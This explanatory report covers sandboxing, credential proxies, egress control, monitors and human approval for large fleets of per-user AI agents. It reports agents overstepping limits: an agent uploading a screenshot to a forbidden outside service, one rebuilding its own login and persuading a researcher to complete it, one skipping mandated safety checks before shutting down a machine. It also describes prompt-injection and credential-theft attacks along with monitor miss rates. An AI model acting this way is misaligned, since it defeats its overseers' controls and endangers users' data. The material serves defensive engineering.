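# Running one AI agent per user or workflow at very large scale: isolation, cost and oversight

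## One agent for each user or workflow

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions. If someone asks for a cheaper energy deal, a chatbot writes advice, while an agent with a browser and access to their email can find the current contract, compare offers, fill in the form for a new one and ask them to approve it. In 2026 several technology companies began to give each customer or business process a separate agent, with its own memory and logins and often its own computer in the cloud. Meta's Muse alone has millions of users. Keeping agents safe has therefore become partly a question about whole populations of agents, since each one may be able to read someone's email and spend their money.

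The technology behind this is only a few years old. According to The Week's *Muse*, an explainer from late November 2026, the chatbots of the early 2020s could generate text but could not take other actions. In 2024 Anthropic's Computer Use let a model see a screen, move a cursor and type. A year later the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an agent with free access to its user's computer and apps, which inspired Meta's Muse. Users ran OpenClaw themselves, at their own risk, whereas Muse and its rivals run on the provider's machines for anyone who signs up, and the provider has to manage all of the agents.

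### One agent through a day

An agent consists of a model, a harness and state. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop, runs the tools and stores the results. The state is whatever the agent keeps between steps and sessions, such as memory notes, files, schedules and logins. In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model a text with the task, the notes so far and a list of tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, such as a request to open the inbox. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops the loop. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything that lasts has to be stored in the state.

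Suppose the agent belongs to a freelance writer. (This example combines features of several products, and no single one works exactly this way.) At seven in the morning, a timer in the harness starts the agent. The harness loads the state, the model calls the tools that read the inbox and calendar, and the writer gets a morning briefing. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, sends a similar briefing, The Indian Express reported. While reading the mail, the agent finds that the writer never billed a magazine for a published article, so it drafts the invoice. Sending it would affect someone outside, so the harness holds the message and asks the writer for approval. The invoice example comes from the experience of an early tester of Dots, OpenAI's agents. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, wrote that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication and that his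 agent prepared the invoice and waited.

An agent costs very little while it waits, because the harness saves its state and ends the loop, so nothing runs. Developers say that the agent sleeps. When the writer taps "approve" three hours later, the harness loads the state again, sends the invoice and logs what it did. After that, the timer starts the agent every few hours to look through the accounts. The user hears nothing about most of these runs, because an agent such as Duet contacts its user only when something needs approval or attention. A run may find something useful, as in an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* in which the price of a television has dropped by $300 since the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. When nobody has given it a task, a dot looks for ways to help, and Riley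 reported that its connections to the owner's apps are read-only in that mode.

By evening the state has grown to include a new note about the magazine, an open refund and perhaps a standing permission. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes a setting for how long a user's permission lasts, though purchases need fresh approval every time. What users can do with this stored material depends on the product. Muse lets them read and edit what it remembers, tell it to forget a person or a topic, or reset everything. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, reported that clearing a dot's retained context means deleting the dot.

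### From one copy for many users to one agent for each

Most online services work differently. When a shop's web application gets more customers, the operator starts more copies of the program. Each copy serves many people, all the copies follow the same code, and any of them can handle a given order. In *Welcome to Agents Week* (April 2026), the network company Cloudflare argued that agents break this model, and summarized the alternative as "One user, one agent, one task". The post compares a web application to a restaurant with a fixed menu and a kitchen built for volume, and an agent to a personal chef, who may need different ingredients and utensils for every meal. An agent's model picks the path through the code as it goes, so each agent needs its own execution environment that lasts until the task is done.

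Cloudflare slightly overstates the novelty of giving each user a separate instance, since a word processor on a laptop also serves one person at a time. The differences now are that one company hosts and operates the millions of separate copies, and that a model chooses the steps. Operators of web services have long tested one copy and trusted the rest, but this is less reliable with agents. Two agents with the same model and harness can behave differently because one has a year of somebody's notes in its memory and access to a bank account, and the other has neither.

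The "one task" part of the formula also fits some agents better than others, so it helps to distinguish three sorts. A per-user agent serves one person across many tasks and keeps that person's memory, files and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let software log in to a service). Muse is one example. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) describes side chats for separate jobs, such as planning a birthday in one and flat hunting in another, with the same memory used in the app and on WhatsApp. Bonifacic's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with one dot for each user and planned for users to run several.

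A workflow agent serves a business process, or one case of it, and has no single owner in the way a user's agent does. OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up for one defined job, and Riley named procurement and invoice processing among the jobs OpenAI had tried internally. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes a looser version, in which a team builds an agent, shares it within the organisation, and has it run on a schedule or answer requests in Slack. Microsoft gives agents their own Windows computers in the cloud, mainly because software has no other way to use many older programs. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, administrators manage these machines with the same tools they use for staff computers, and can give an agent's identity tighter limits than a person's.

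Workflow agents and per-user agents differ in whose authority they use. A workflow agent like Microsoft's or OpenAI's logs in as itself, so the records show which actions were its own. A per-user agent often logs in as the person, so a shop or bank may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with the person or the agent. According to The Week, Amazon said it blocked Muse because the agent did not identify itself as an agent when it browsed for its users.

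Either sort may start sub-agents, which do one piece of a job, return the result and end. Bonifacic reported in December that a dot opens separate threads in ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and for programming, to complete a job. These short-lived sub-agents come closest to Cloudflare's "one user, one agent, one task". They also make it hard to count agents, since one customer may have one in the morning and nine by midday.

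### Virtual machines, containers and isolates

Where each agent runs determines how well the provider can isolate it, which means stopping it from reaching other agents, their data or the host system. The strongest common form of isolation is the virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, disks and network. Software called a hypervisor keeps the VMs on one physical server apart. A container uses fewer resources than a VM. It packages a program with its own view of the system but normally shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let one container reach another. An isolate uses even fewer resources. It is a compartment with its own memory inside a single running process, and it suits small programs.

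Most personal agents on sale use the heavier option, a full VM or cloud computer for each agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises every user a dedicated VM that holds both the agent and the person's data and that no one else's agent can access. Claude Duet also has a VM with its own browser, and each dot works from its own cloud computer. Cloudflare's post argues for isolates instead. By its figures, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, which makes it roughly 100 times faster to start than a container and up to 100 times more memory-efficient. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument, since it has sold a platform that runs on isolates for eight years. It concedes that coding agents need a container because they need a file system and run arbitrary programs. It objects to giving a full container to agents that only make a few calls to other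 services and return a result.

### How many agents there are

Published figures mix up at least four quantities: downloads, accounts, active users and agents running at once. Muse is the only one of the new services with enough numbers to show how much these differ.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and soon added Canada. Hindustan Times reported Sensor Tower's count of more than 10 million app downloads a little over a month after the launch. ChatGPT's mobile app had 3.7 million in its first weeks, though its web version was already out. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up accounts, according to Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, for the Associated Press. Far fewer people used it regularly. At about the start of October, just over 3 million people gave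 Muse at least one instruction a week, out of more than 4 million who used it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal Meta data. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that Zuckerberg put daily use at roughly a quarter of the 10 million on the October call, or about 2.5 million people. It also gives a retention rate of 23% after 14 days, against an average of 16% for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude.

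The most recent totals are hardly more up to date. The Week gave 11 million downloads in late November, which would mean growth had slowed sharply after the first month, unless the number was already old. In December, T3's *Meta is open to building a smartphone, buoyed by Muse Charm success* still gave "over 10 million reported users". Neither figure is much help in judging use in the countries Meta added after launch, including Britain in November and Brazil on 3 December, according to Veja's *Como é o Muse, nova IA da Meta que chega ao Brasil*. Zuckerberg is planning for far more users. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* quotes him as saying that Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years.

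Fewer public numbers are available for the other services. OpenAI released Dots to subscribers of its more expensive plans on 29 September, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to Europe on 2 December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Business customers also have them, and they are on by default for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), and roughly that many people could have a dot. The number who do is unknown. The nearest measured figure is for Codex, which had more than 5 million weekly users by July, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

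Claude Duet is a research preview with a waiting list for American subscribers, and Google was still testing its agent, Gemini Spark, in late November. Instinct, a one-year-old startup whose agent lives in iMessage and WhatsApp, admits people by invitation or from a waiting list. Hindustan Times reported that Instinct's user base was growing by about 10% a day in October, but did not give the total number of users. At that rate the user base would double about every week, which no service can sustain for long.

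These figures don't give the number of agents running at one moment, and no operator seems to have published it. Cloudflare's post estimates the scale by supposing that each of the more than 100 million knowledge workers in the United States had an assistant, and that 15% of the assistants were active at once. Fifteen percent of 100 million is 15 million simultaneous sessions, which would take 300,000 to 600,000 server processors at 25 to 50 users per processor. The post instead gives about 24 million sessions and half a million to a million processors, but 24 million sessions would need 160 million workers. The 15% is also an assumption. The Muse figures suggest a much smaller number today. If 2.5 million agents each worked for one hour a day, spread evenly around the clock, about 100,000 would be running at any moment. That hour is a guess too, and an agent that checks its user's accounts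 every few hours may run on days when the user never opens the app.

An operator's computing costs depend on how many agents run at once, but the amount of private data it has to protect depends on the total number of accounts. That total includes abandoned accounts, because an inactive agent's memory and logins remain stored until somebody deletes them.

### What can go wrong, and four views of what to do

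The attack most often discussed for personal agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The freelance writer's agent reads every incoming email, and one might contain an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. The model receives the email and the user's instructions as a single stream of text, with no reliable marker of which words to obey. Hindustan Times reported that Meta has trained Muse to resist such attacks, though some security researchers think it remains susceptible. An agent can also do harm without an attacker. The Week describes one that added 72 eggs to a shopping order unprompted.

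An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Several defences can limit that damage. A provider can keep credentials in a separate store, so that the harness logs in to a service and the model never sees the password. Meta and Anthropic both do this. Egress control restricts what data can leave the agent's environment and where it can go. In Muse, a second program called the Sentinel must approve everything that goes out to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* lists its three possible verdicts as allow, block, or refer to the user. A monitor is software, often another model, that checks an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI's monitor for Dots can pause or stop an agent.

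Most companies use several of these defences together, and the disagreement is over which to rely on most. Some would confine each agent, giving it its own machine and so little access that even a hijacked one can do only limited harm. Others want people to approve what matters and answer for the outcome, although Meta's own executives told Axios that users who face too many requests approve them by reflex. Others would rely on automated monitors, because no human staff could read what millions of agents do in a day. A fourth group would govern the whole population of agents by giving them identities, limiting what they do collectively, and making changes to a small share of them first. The best choice depends on facts that are still partly unknown. Isolation may not hold against capable agents, and even if it does, it may not prevent the worst problems, since a confined agent still has access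 to its owner's mailbox. Giving every agent a VM, a monitor or human review costs money. Some failures may be too rare or too spread out to show up in any one agent's records. Agents that share a model may fail one by one or all at about the same time, and in the second case operators may have very little time to stop them and undo what they did.

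## The view that each agent should be confined to its own machine

Engineers who rely mainly on confinement argue that because a language model's behaviour is probabilistic, training and filters can make harmful actions rarer but cannot rule them out. They therefore want ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time, to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says that better models and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, but that the possible damage grows with every new permission. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

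Anthropic's figures for its own probabilistic defences show why the engineers want another safeguard behind them. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can take over an agent. About 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, then a recent model, and 5–6% succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 tries. At the 0.1% rate, one such attack on each of ten million personal agents would take over about 10,000 of them. This is only a rough indication of scale, since newer models may do better and ordinary spam is probably cruder than the benchmark's attacks. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, also has an automatic mode in which a second model screens each action. That screen misses about 17% of the actions that overstep what the user wanted.

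Some attacks give a model nothing suspicious to detect. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences against prompt injection look for instructions that did not come from the user, and here the user had entered them. Only a rule outside the model could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the credentials file out of reach or by blocking the upload. Anthropic describes such deterministic limits as the backstop when probabilistic defences miss an attack.

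An agent can also leak data when nobody is attacking it. Engineers at Microsoft described several such cases in August 2026, after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In one, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. The network allowed the upload even though the prompt had forbidden it. The image was only a test, but a customer's data could have left by the same route. The engineers concluded that "if the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it".

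Meta's team took the same starting point for Muse. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that any such agent will make mistakes and that attackers will reach it through the data it reads, however strong the model is. The team therefore "designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack". Meta also runs a public bug bounty that pays up to $300,000 for a report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

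All three companies sell agents, and a believable limit on the damage an agent can do helps them sell agents with more access. Simon Willison, an independent developer and blogger, does not have that interest and reached much the same view. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which Claude noticed that it had started malware and tried to stop it. The screening model in automatic mode had let the malware start, then blocked the command to shut it down. Willison agreed with the researcher behind the case that an agent that might attract an attacker is safe only in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs.

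### Six isolation methods

The kernel enforces most of the isolation. To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel's handling of these calls can take over everything that kernel controls. Most isolation methods therefore differ in which kernel handles the agent's calls and in who else depends on that kernel.

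The methods below run roughly from the weakest boundary to the strongest. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's developer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*. The figures for isolates come from Cloudflare, and those for containers follow from its claim that isolates are about 100 times lighter than containers.

| Method | What neighbours share | What an attacker must break | Start-up time and memory |
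|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel and most of the machine's software | The sandbox's rules or the kernel | Starts with the program; very little extra memory |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel, or a careless configuration | A few hundred milliseconds; up to a few hundred megabytes |
| Container with gVisor | The real kernel, behind a substitute | gVisor, then the real kernel | Similar to a container, but slower at some work |
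| Isolate | One running process and its language runtime | The runtime | A few milliseconds; a few megabytes |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the physical server | The hypervisor or its few simulated devices | Under 125 milliseconds; under 5 MiB on top of what the agent's own system uses |
| Full VM | The hypervisor and the physical server | The hypervisor or its many simulated devices | Usually seconds or more; often several gigabytes |

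A process sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system applies to an ordinary program. Bubblewrap can do this on Linux, and Seatbelt can on a Mac. The agent's commands run beside everything else on the machine, but the kernel blocks them from writing outside certain folders or opening their own network connections. This works well for a programmer who runs one agent on a laptop, but much less well for a cloud provider, because strangers' agents would share one kernel.

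The protection a container gives depends on its settings. Anthropic's example of a hardened container removes the special privileges that Linux can grant to programs, makes the container's system files read-only, cuts off network access and runs the agent as an ordinary user. It also caps memory at two gigabytes and the number of processes at 100, so that one agent cannot use up the resources that others need. Docker, the most widely used container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an operator can block more, but the remaining calls still go to the kernel that the containers share.

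gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs between the container and the real kernel. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself, running as an ordinary, unprivileged program. Malicious code therefore has to defeat gVisor first, and even then it has only limited access to the real kernel. Pure computation runs at full speed under gVisor, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing a software package often means opening thousands of small files, so gVisor is likely to slow coding agents noticeably.

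Isolates are hard to place in this order because an isolate's code may share a process with many other customers' code, but it cannot make system calls directly. It can use only the functions offered by the surrounding runtime, such as a JavaScript engine, so an attacker has to find a flaw in that runtime. For agents that need to run arbitrary programs, Cloudflare uses a sandboxed VM instead, and its isolate platform on the same machine runs the trusted code that filters the agent's traffic.

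A microVM gives each agent its own kernel with much less overhead than an ordinary VM. Firecracker, the best-known example, leaves out most of the simulated hardware that an ordinary VM has, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. A flaw in the agent's kernel does not directly compromise the server, because the hypervisor and the processor's virtualization features still separate the two. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because it wanted a separate kernel for each agent that runs model-written code, and start-up fast enough for a person to wait for.

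A full VM uses the same kind of boundary but simulates a complete computer, so an agent can use a browser and install software as a person would. Anthropic's guide warns that a VM is not automatically safer than gVisor, since its security depends on the hypervisor and the code that simulates devices. A full VM may therefore be slightly easier to attack than a microVM, and people usually choose one because the agent needs a whole computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*, each Muse VM has two processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. Two users obtained these details by asking Muse to run system commands, and Meta has not confirmed them.

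### Credential proxies and egress control

Isolating an agent completely would be safe, but the agent would be useless because it has to read mail, call services and download software. Operators therefore leave only one way out, through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can inspect or refuse it. In the hardened container described above, the only exit is a local connection to a proxy on the host. In a Firecracker design, the VM has no outside network interface and sends everything through a virtual socket to a similar proxy. Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, but those connections fail because there is no other route out.

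The simplest proxy uses an allowlist, a list of permitted internet addresses. Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, so the proxy sees which site the agent names but not what it sends. An attacker can exploit this by naming a permitted site in the visible part of a request and a different one in the encrypted part, a technique called domain fronting. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it, encrypts it again and forwards it. The operator has to install this proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that the agent's programs accept the proxy in place of the real site.

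Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced this kind of decryption together with lists of allowed and denied sites. Operators can set a separate policy for each sandbox and change it while the agent is running. For example, they could allow access to a software registry while the agent installs what it needs, then block it before the agent reads any private files. In one of Cloudflare's code samples, the proxy lets through only GET requests, which fetch data, and logs and refuses everything else. That rule would stop an ordinary upload but not a GET request with stolen text in the web address, so an operator would still need a list of allowed sites.

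An allowlist can also permit more than its author intended. The list for Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, had to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. Anthropic's engineers now think of allowing a site as allowing every function it offers. They added a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests with the session token issued to the agent's VM. The proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

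The same exit is a convenient place to add credentials. The agent sends a request without a password or key, and the proxy attaches it as the request leaves. Docker's *Security model* describes this arrangement for its sandboxes, where the agent has full control inside its VM but the credentials never enter it. A hijacked agent can still misuse a service while it is connected, but it cannot steal a key for an attacker to use elsewhere later.

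Microsoft goes further by giving the agent's tools a handle, a meaningless string that only the proxy can exchange for the real credential. Standard tools such as git, which programmers use to store and share code, expect to find a credential, and the handle takes its place. For example, if the agent is uploading changes to one branch of a code repository, the proxy accepts the handle only once, during that tool call, and only for that repository and operation. Microsoft built this after an early test in which the agent's access token expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, reconstructed the login procedure, persuaded a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for later.

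Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that short-lived access matters more as agents multiply. Companies designed service accounts, the logins they give to software, for programs that run for years, such as a payroll system. The keys to these accounts often last a long time and give broad access. If an agent runs for ten minutes but its key works for a year, someone could find the key in memory or logs and reuse it after the agent has finished. A company may review its employees' permissions every quarter, but it needs software to grant and withdraw an agent's permissions as the agent works.

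These mechanisms leave two gaps. First, secrets can arrive as ordinary data. Microsoft's agent once found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it, and no proxy was in a position to prevent that. Microsoft is now piloting a filter that removes recognizable secrets from tool results before the model receives them. Second, an agent can use legitimate access badly without breaking any access rule. The same agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one in its memory. Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval for any change and forbids deletion, so even Microsoft, which strongly favors confinement, relies partly on human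 approval.

### How Muse sends an email

Muse combines several of these methods. Inside each user's VM, Meta adds a second boundary, a container it calls the runtime cell, built with the standard Linux tool systemd-nspawn. The harness, the user's working files and all the tools run in the cell, while the services that protect the user run outside it on the same VM. Sheasha describes this as two security domains on one machine.

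An agent with administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The cell has its own copy of the operating system's files, so the agent does not see the disk that holds the user's more sensitive data. The agent also cannot inspect other programs' memory, reconfigure the network or make some system calls. This fits with Tom's Hardware's account, in which one user had Muse read the kernel's message log and the command failed for lack of permission.

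Suppose the freelance writer uses Muse and types, "Answer the editor and attach the invoice." The phone app connects directly to the writer's VM, where the message reaches the harness in the runtime cell. The harness assembles the text for the model and sends it to Meta's model servers, which are separate from the VM. A service called hatch-safety, outside the cell, runs its own models and classifiers on the request and the reply to look for signs of prompt injection and severe misuse.

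The model replies with a tool call to fetch the editor's email. The harness has no real access token for the mailbox. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a separate authentication program stores the real tokens and gives the model surrogate tokens that are worthless by themselves. The request then reaches the Sentinel, the program that controls all outgoing traffic. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that the Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorizes the action. When connecting the account, the writer allowed Muse to read mail, so the request can leave, and the real token replaces the surrogate at the network boundary.

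The editor's email enters the model's context in the next turn of the loop, and any instructions hidden in it take effect then. The classifiers in hatch-safety may catch them. If they don't, and the model tries to post the writer's bank statement to an unfamiliar site, the Sentinel should find no policy covering the upload, and the writer would get a question about an upload they never requested.

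Ordinarily, the model drafts a reply and calls the tool that sends mail. Muse has separate permissions for reading and sending, and Meta lists sending an email among the sensitive actions that Muse checks with the user first. The message goes out, with the real token attached, only after the user approves the request. Muse then records the message in a log that the user can read. The user can limit the approval to this one message or, as Axios reported, extend it to a task, a service or a period of time.

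A broad approval weakens the design. If the writer lets Muse send mail freely for a month, that permission covers a hijacked agent emailing the bank statement to a stranger as well as one working as intended and emailing an invoice. The Sentinel could still block the email to the stranger if the policy also limited recipients or attachments, but a user who set up the permission to avoid interruptions may not have added such limits.

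The design also isolates the agent from its guard, the Sentinel, less strongly than it isolates users from each other. Meta separates users with VMs, but it separates the agent from the Sentinel with a container, so the two share a kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let a hijacked Muse reach the Sentinel and its owner's stored logins, though not, by itself, anyone else's. Meta's restrictions on system calls make such an attack harder. Microsoft keeps its proxy and credentials outside the agent's microVM, where the same flaw would not expose them.

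### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic contains Claude differently in three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session, and Claude cannot access the user's computer. This keeps the damage it could do small but also limits the work it can take on. Most of the security work before launch was traditional work to protect Anthropic's own systems and keep customers isolated from one another.

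Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine and needs access to that person's files and commands to be useful. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were approving requests without much thought. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the project folder and denies network access by default. Actions within those limits no longer needed approval, so permission requests fell by 84%. The sandbox improved supervision as well as security, since programmers with fewer requests to review can pay more attention to each one.

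Claude Cowork does office work on a user's desktop, and its typical user cannot read the commands that Claude writes. Anthropic first ran it in a full VM with its own Linux kernel. The only parts of the computer available inside the VM are the folders the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's logins stay in the computer's password store. For each shared folder, the user can let Claude read only, read and write, or read and write but not delete.

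That last option matters because a VM does not protect what the user shares with it. A compromised Claude could still ruin every file in a folder it can write to. Docker's sandboxes offer another remedy. They normally let an agent write directly to the current folder, but in clone mode the agent reads the original and makes its changes in a private copy.

Anthropic concludes from these products that the strength of isolation should depend on how well the user can supervise the agent. A programmer can judge whether a command is dangerous, so a light sandbox with occasional questions may be enough, and too many barriers would waste their time. An office worker asked to approve deleting every file that matches some pattern can only guess, so the limits have to hold without their help.

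By this rule a mass-market agent needs the strictest kind of boundary, and Muse has one. But the rule can also apply to each kind of action separately. Almost anyone can judge whether to send an invoice to a particular editor, but very few of Muse's users could judge a command that changes file permissions. Muse's design fits this distinction, since it lets the agent run commands in its cell without asking the user but asks about messages and purchases.

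Stronger isolation makes an agent harder to monitor. The security software that companies install on staff computers to detect intrusions cannot see inside Cowork's VM. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

### Why the agent loop moved outside the VM

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent, including its loop, ran inside the VM. This made it more secure in one respect than Claude Code, which has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. An injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without them. Cowork had no such process, so nothing in the system could grant an exception.

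Anthropic moved the loop out of the VM anyway, mainly for reliability. Whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not explain the problem. With the loop outside, Claude can still answer the user and help fix the problem, while the commands it writes still run inside the VM. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, since the VM still controls which files and sites those commands can reach.

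Microsoft moved its loop out of the agent's machine to protect the harness from the agent. Its first design, inherited from coding assistants, put the harness, the tools, the credentials and the model's code on one machine, so the agent could read the login procedure in the harness's source code. Its engineers argue that better checks inside the harness would not have solved this, because code running beside a check can change it or shut it down. The loop now runs in a trusted environment, and the model's code runs in a microVM with a narrow connection to it. The agent can install anything in the microVM but cannot reach the programs that control it.

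The harness can stay in the runtime cell with the agent's tools, as it does in Muse, where Meta treats the whole cell as possibly hostile. This is safe only because Muse's harness has no real passwords and cannot approve its own traffic. In Microsoft's design the harness can set policy and arrange access, so it has to run elsewhere. Either arrangement can work as long as code that an attacker might control runs on a separate machine, or at least in a separate container, from any code that can lift the restrictions. Running the harness outside the cell adds a danger that Muse avoids, because the model's output still steers the harness. If the harness can grant exceptions on request, an attacker only has to get the model to request one.

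### What the agents still share

Giving each agent its own VM separates the agents' files, memory and running programs, but not everything they depend on. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for a security boundary to hold. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends that sandbox designers list these components, along with any remaining assumptions about the kernel, the software that runs the VMs and the system that manages them. For a service with millions of agents, the list includes several components that all the agents share.

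The most obvious shared component is the model. Ten million Muse agents in ten million VMs run on the same family of models, so a prompt that fools one agent may well fool many others. The agents also share inference servers, the machines that run the model. A VM can keep a user's notes apart from everyone else's, but whenever the agent needs the model, it has to send the relevant notes to those servers. Sheasha says that Muse sends limited data out of the VM for this purpose and for telemetry, the technical reports that a program sends to its maker.

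Connectors are programs that link an agent to services such as email. Muse's connectors for outside services follow a common set of instructions that Meta wrote, so an error in one connector could affect everyone who uses it. A remote connector adds a risk because its owner can change it at any time. Anthropic notes that a person can read the code of a tool on their own machine and keep it at one version, while a tool on someone else's server may behave differently after the user has approved it. Microsoft found that a connector could quietly extend what it did after the company had accepted it, and that the protocol between agent and connector had no way to detect the change.

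Updates also reach every VM through one channel. Anthropic had a mild problem of this kind in Cowork, where updates to the VM caused problems for the connectors running inside it, though nobody lost data. The company moved those connectors out of the VM. The same channel could deliver a faulty or malicious harness just as widely, and separate VMs would not slow its spread.

The control plane is the software that creates, starts and stops the VMs and controls who can connect to each one. It needs some access to all of them, so an attacker who takes it over does not have to break out of any VM. Operators' other internal systems matter for the same reason. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* a flaw that could have let a Muse user into sensitive internal Meta databases.

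Giving each agent its own VM also does not prevent the operator from accessing it. Meta's policy forbids staff to look into users' VMs, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, conceded to Wired that the company technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta plans to remove that possibility with a Confidential VM, encrypted entirely under a key that only the user has. AI Central reports that Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, to design it. The text of each request would still have to reach a model, so users' privacy would depend as much on the protection of the inference servers as on the encryption of the VM.

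## The view that a person should approve and answer for what agents do

Confinement limits what an agent can reach, but an action it permits can still be a bad idea. The freelance writer's agent may have permission to email the magazine's editor, but only the writer knows that the editor's father died on Monday and that the invoice should wait a week. Because of cases like this, people who favour human approval want somebody who knows the situation to see an important action before it happens, to be able to refuse it, and to answer for it afterwards.

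Part of their argument is legal. A court can order a person or a company to pay damages, but an agent owns nothing and cannot pay. In the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) add in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company cannot excuse itself by saying its agent behaved unpredictably, because published incidents have made unpredictable behaviour foreseeable. If a person will have to answer for the agent anyway, it seems fair to let that person approve its actions beforehand.

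Another argument for this view is that rules written in advance leave things out, so human judgment is needed. Blycha and colleagues take an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent runs an online business profitably by dubious means. A spending cap and a list of approved trading partners would not stop the agent from misleading customers about prices, but a person who looked at the prices might.

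A person can also refuse a harmful action when instructions hidden in a web page have hijacked the agent. In Claude Duet, the approval request sits outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can grant approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). An attacker then has to make the harmful request look routine to the agent's owner, which the evidence below suggests is not always hard.

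### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

People can supervise an agent before, during or after its actions. With approval beforehand, the harness holds the action until someone says yes. This can prevent harm, but the work stops until then, and every request takes some of the reviewer's attention.

Under live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Muse users can follow it as it browses and take over at any point, and a dot's owner can open its cloud computer to check on it. Duet shows a task list and accepts new instructions during a job, although NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* reported that users could not view its browser at launch. People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, and much of the appeal of these agents is that they can work unattended.

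With review afterwards, a person checks a batch of finished actions or a sample of them. Muse makes this possible by recording everything it has done, everything it plans to do and every permission the user has granted. Batch review takes the least time and suits work that is easy to correct, such as draft documents, file labels and calendar entries, but it comes too late to stop an agent from sending a bank statement to a stranger.

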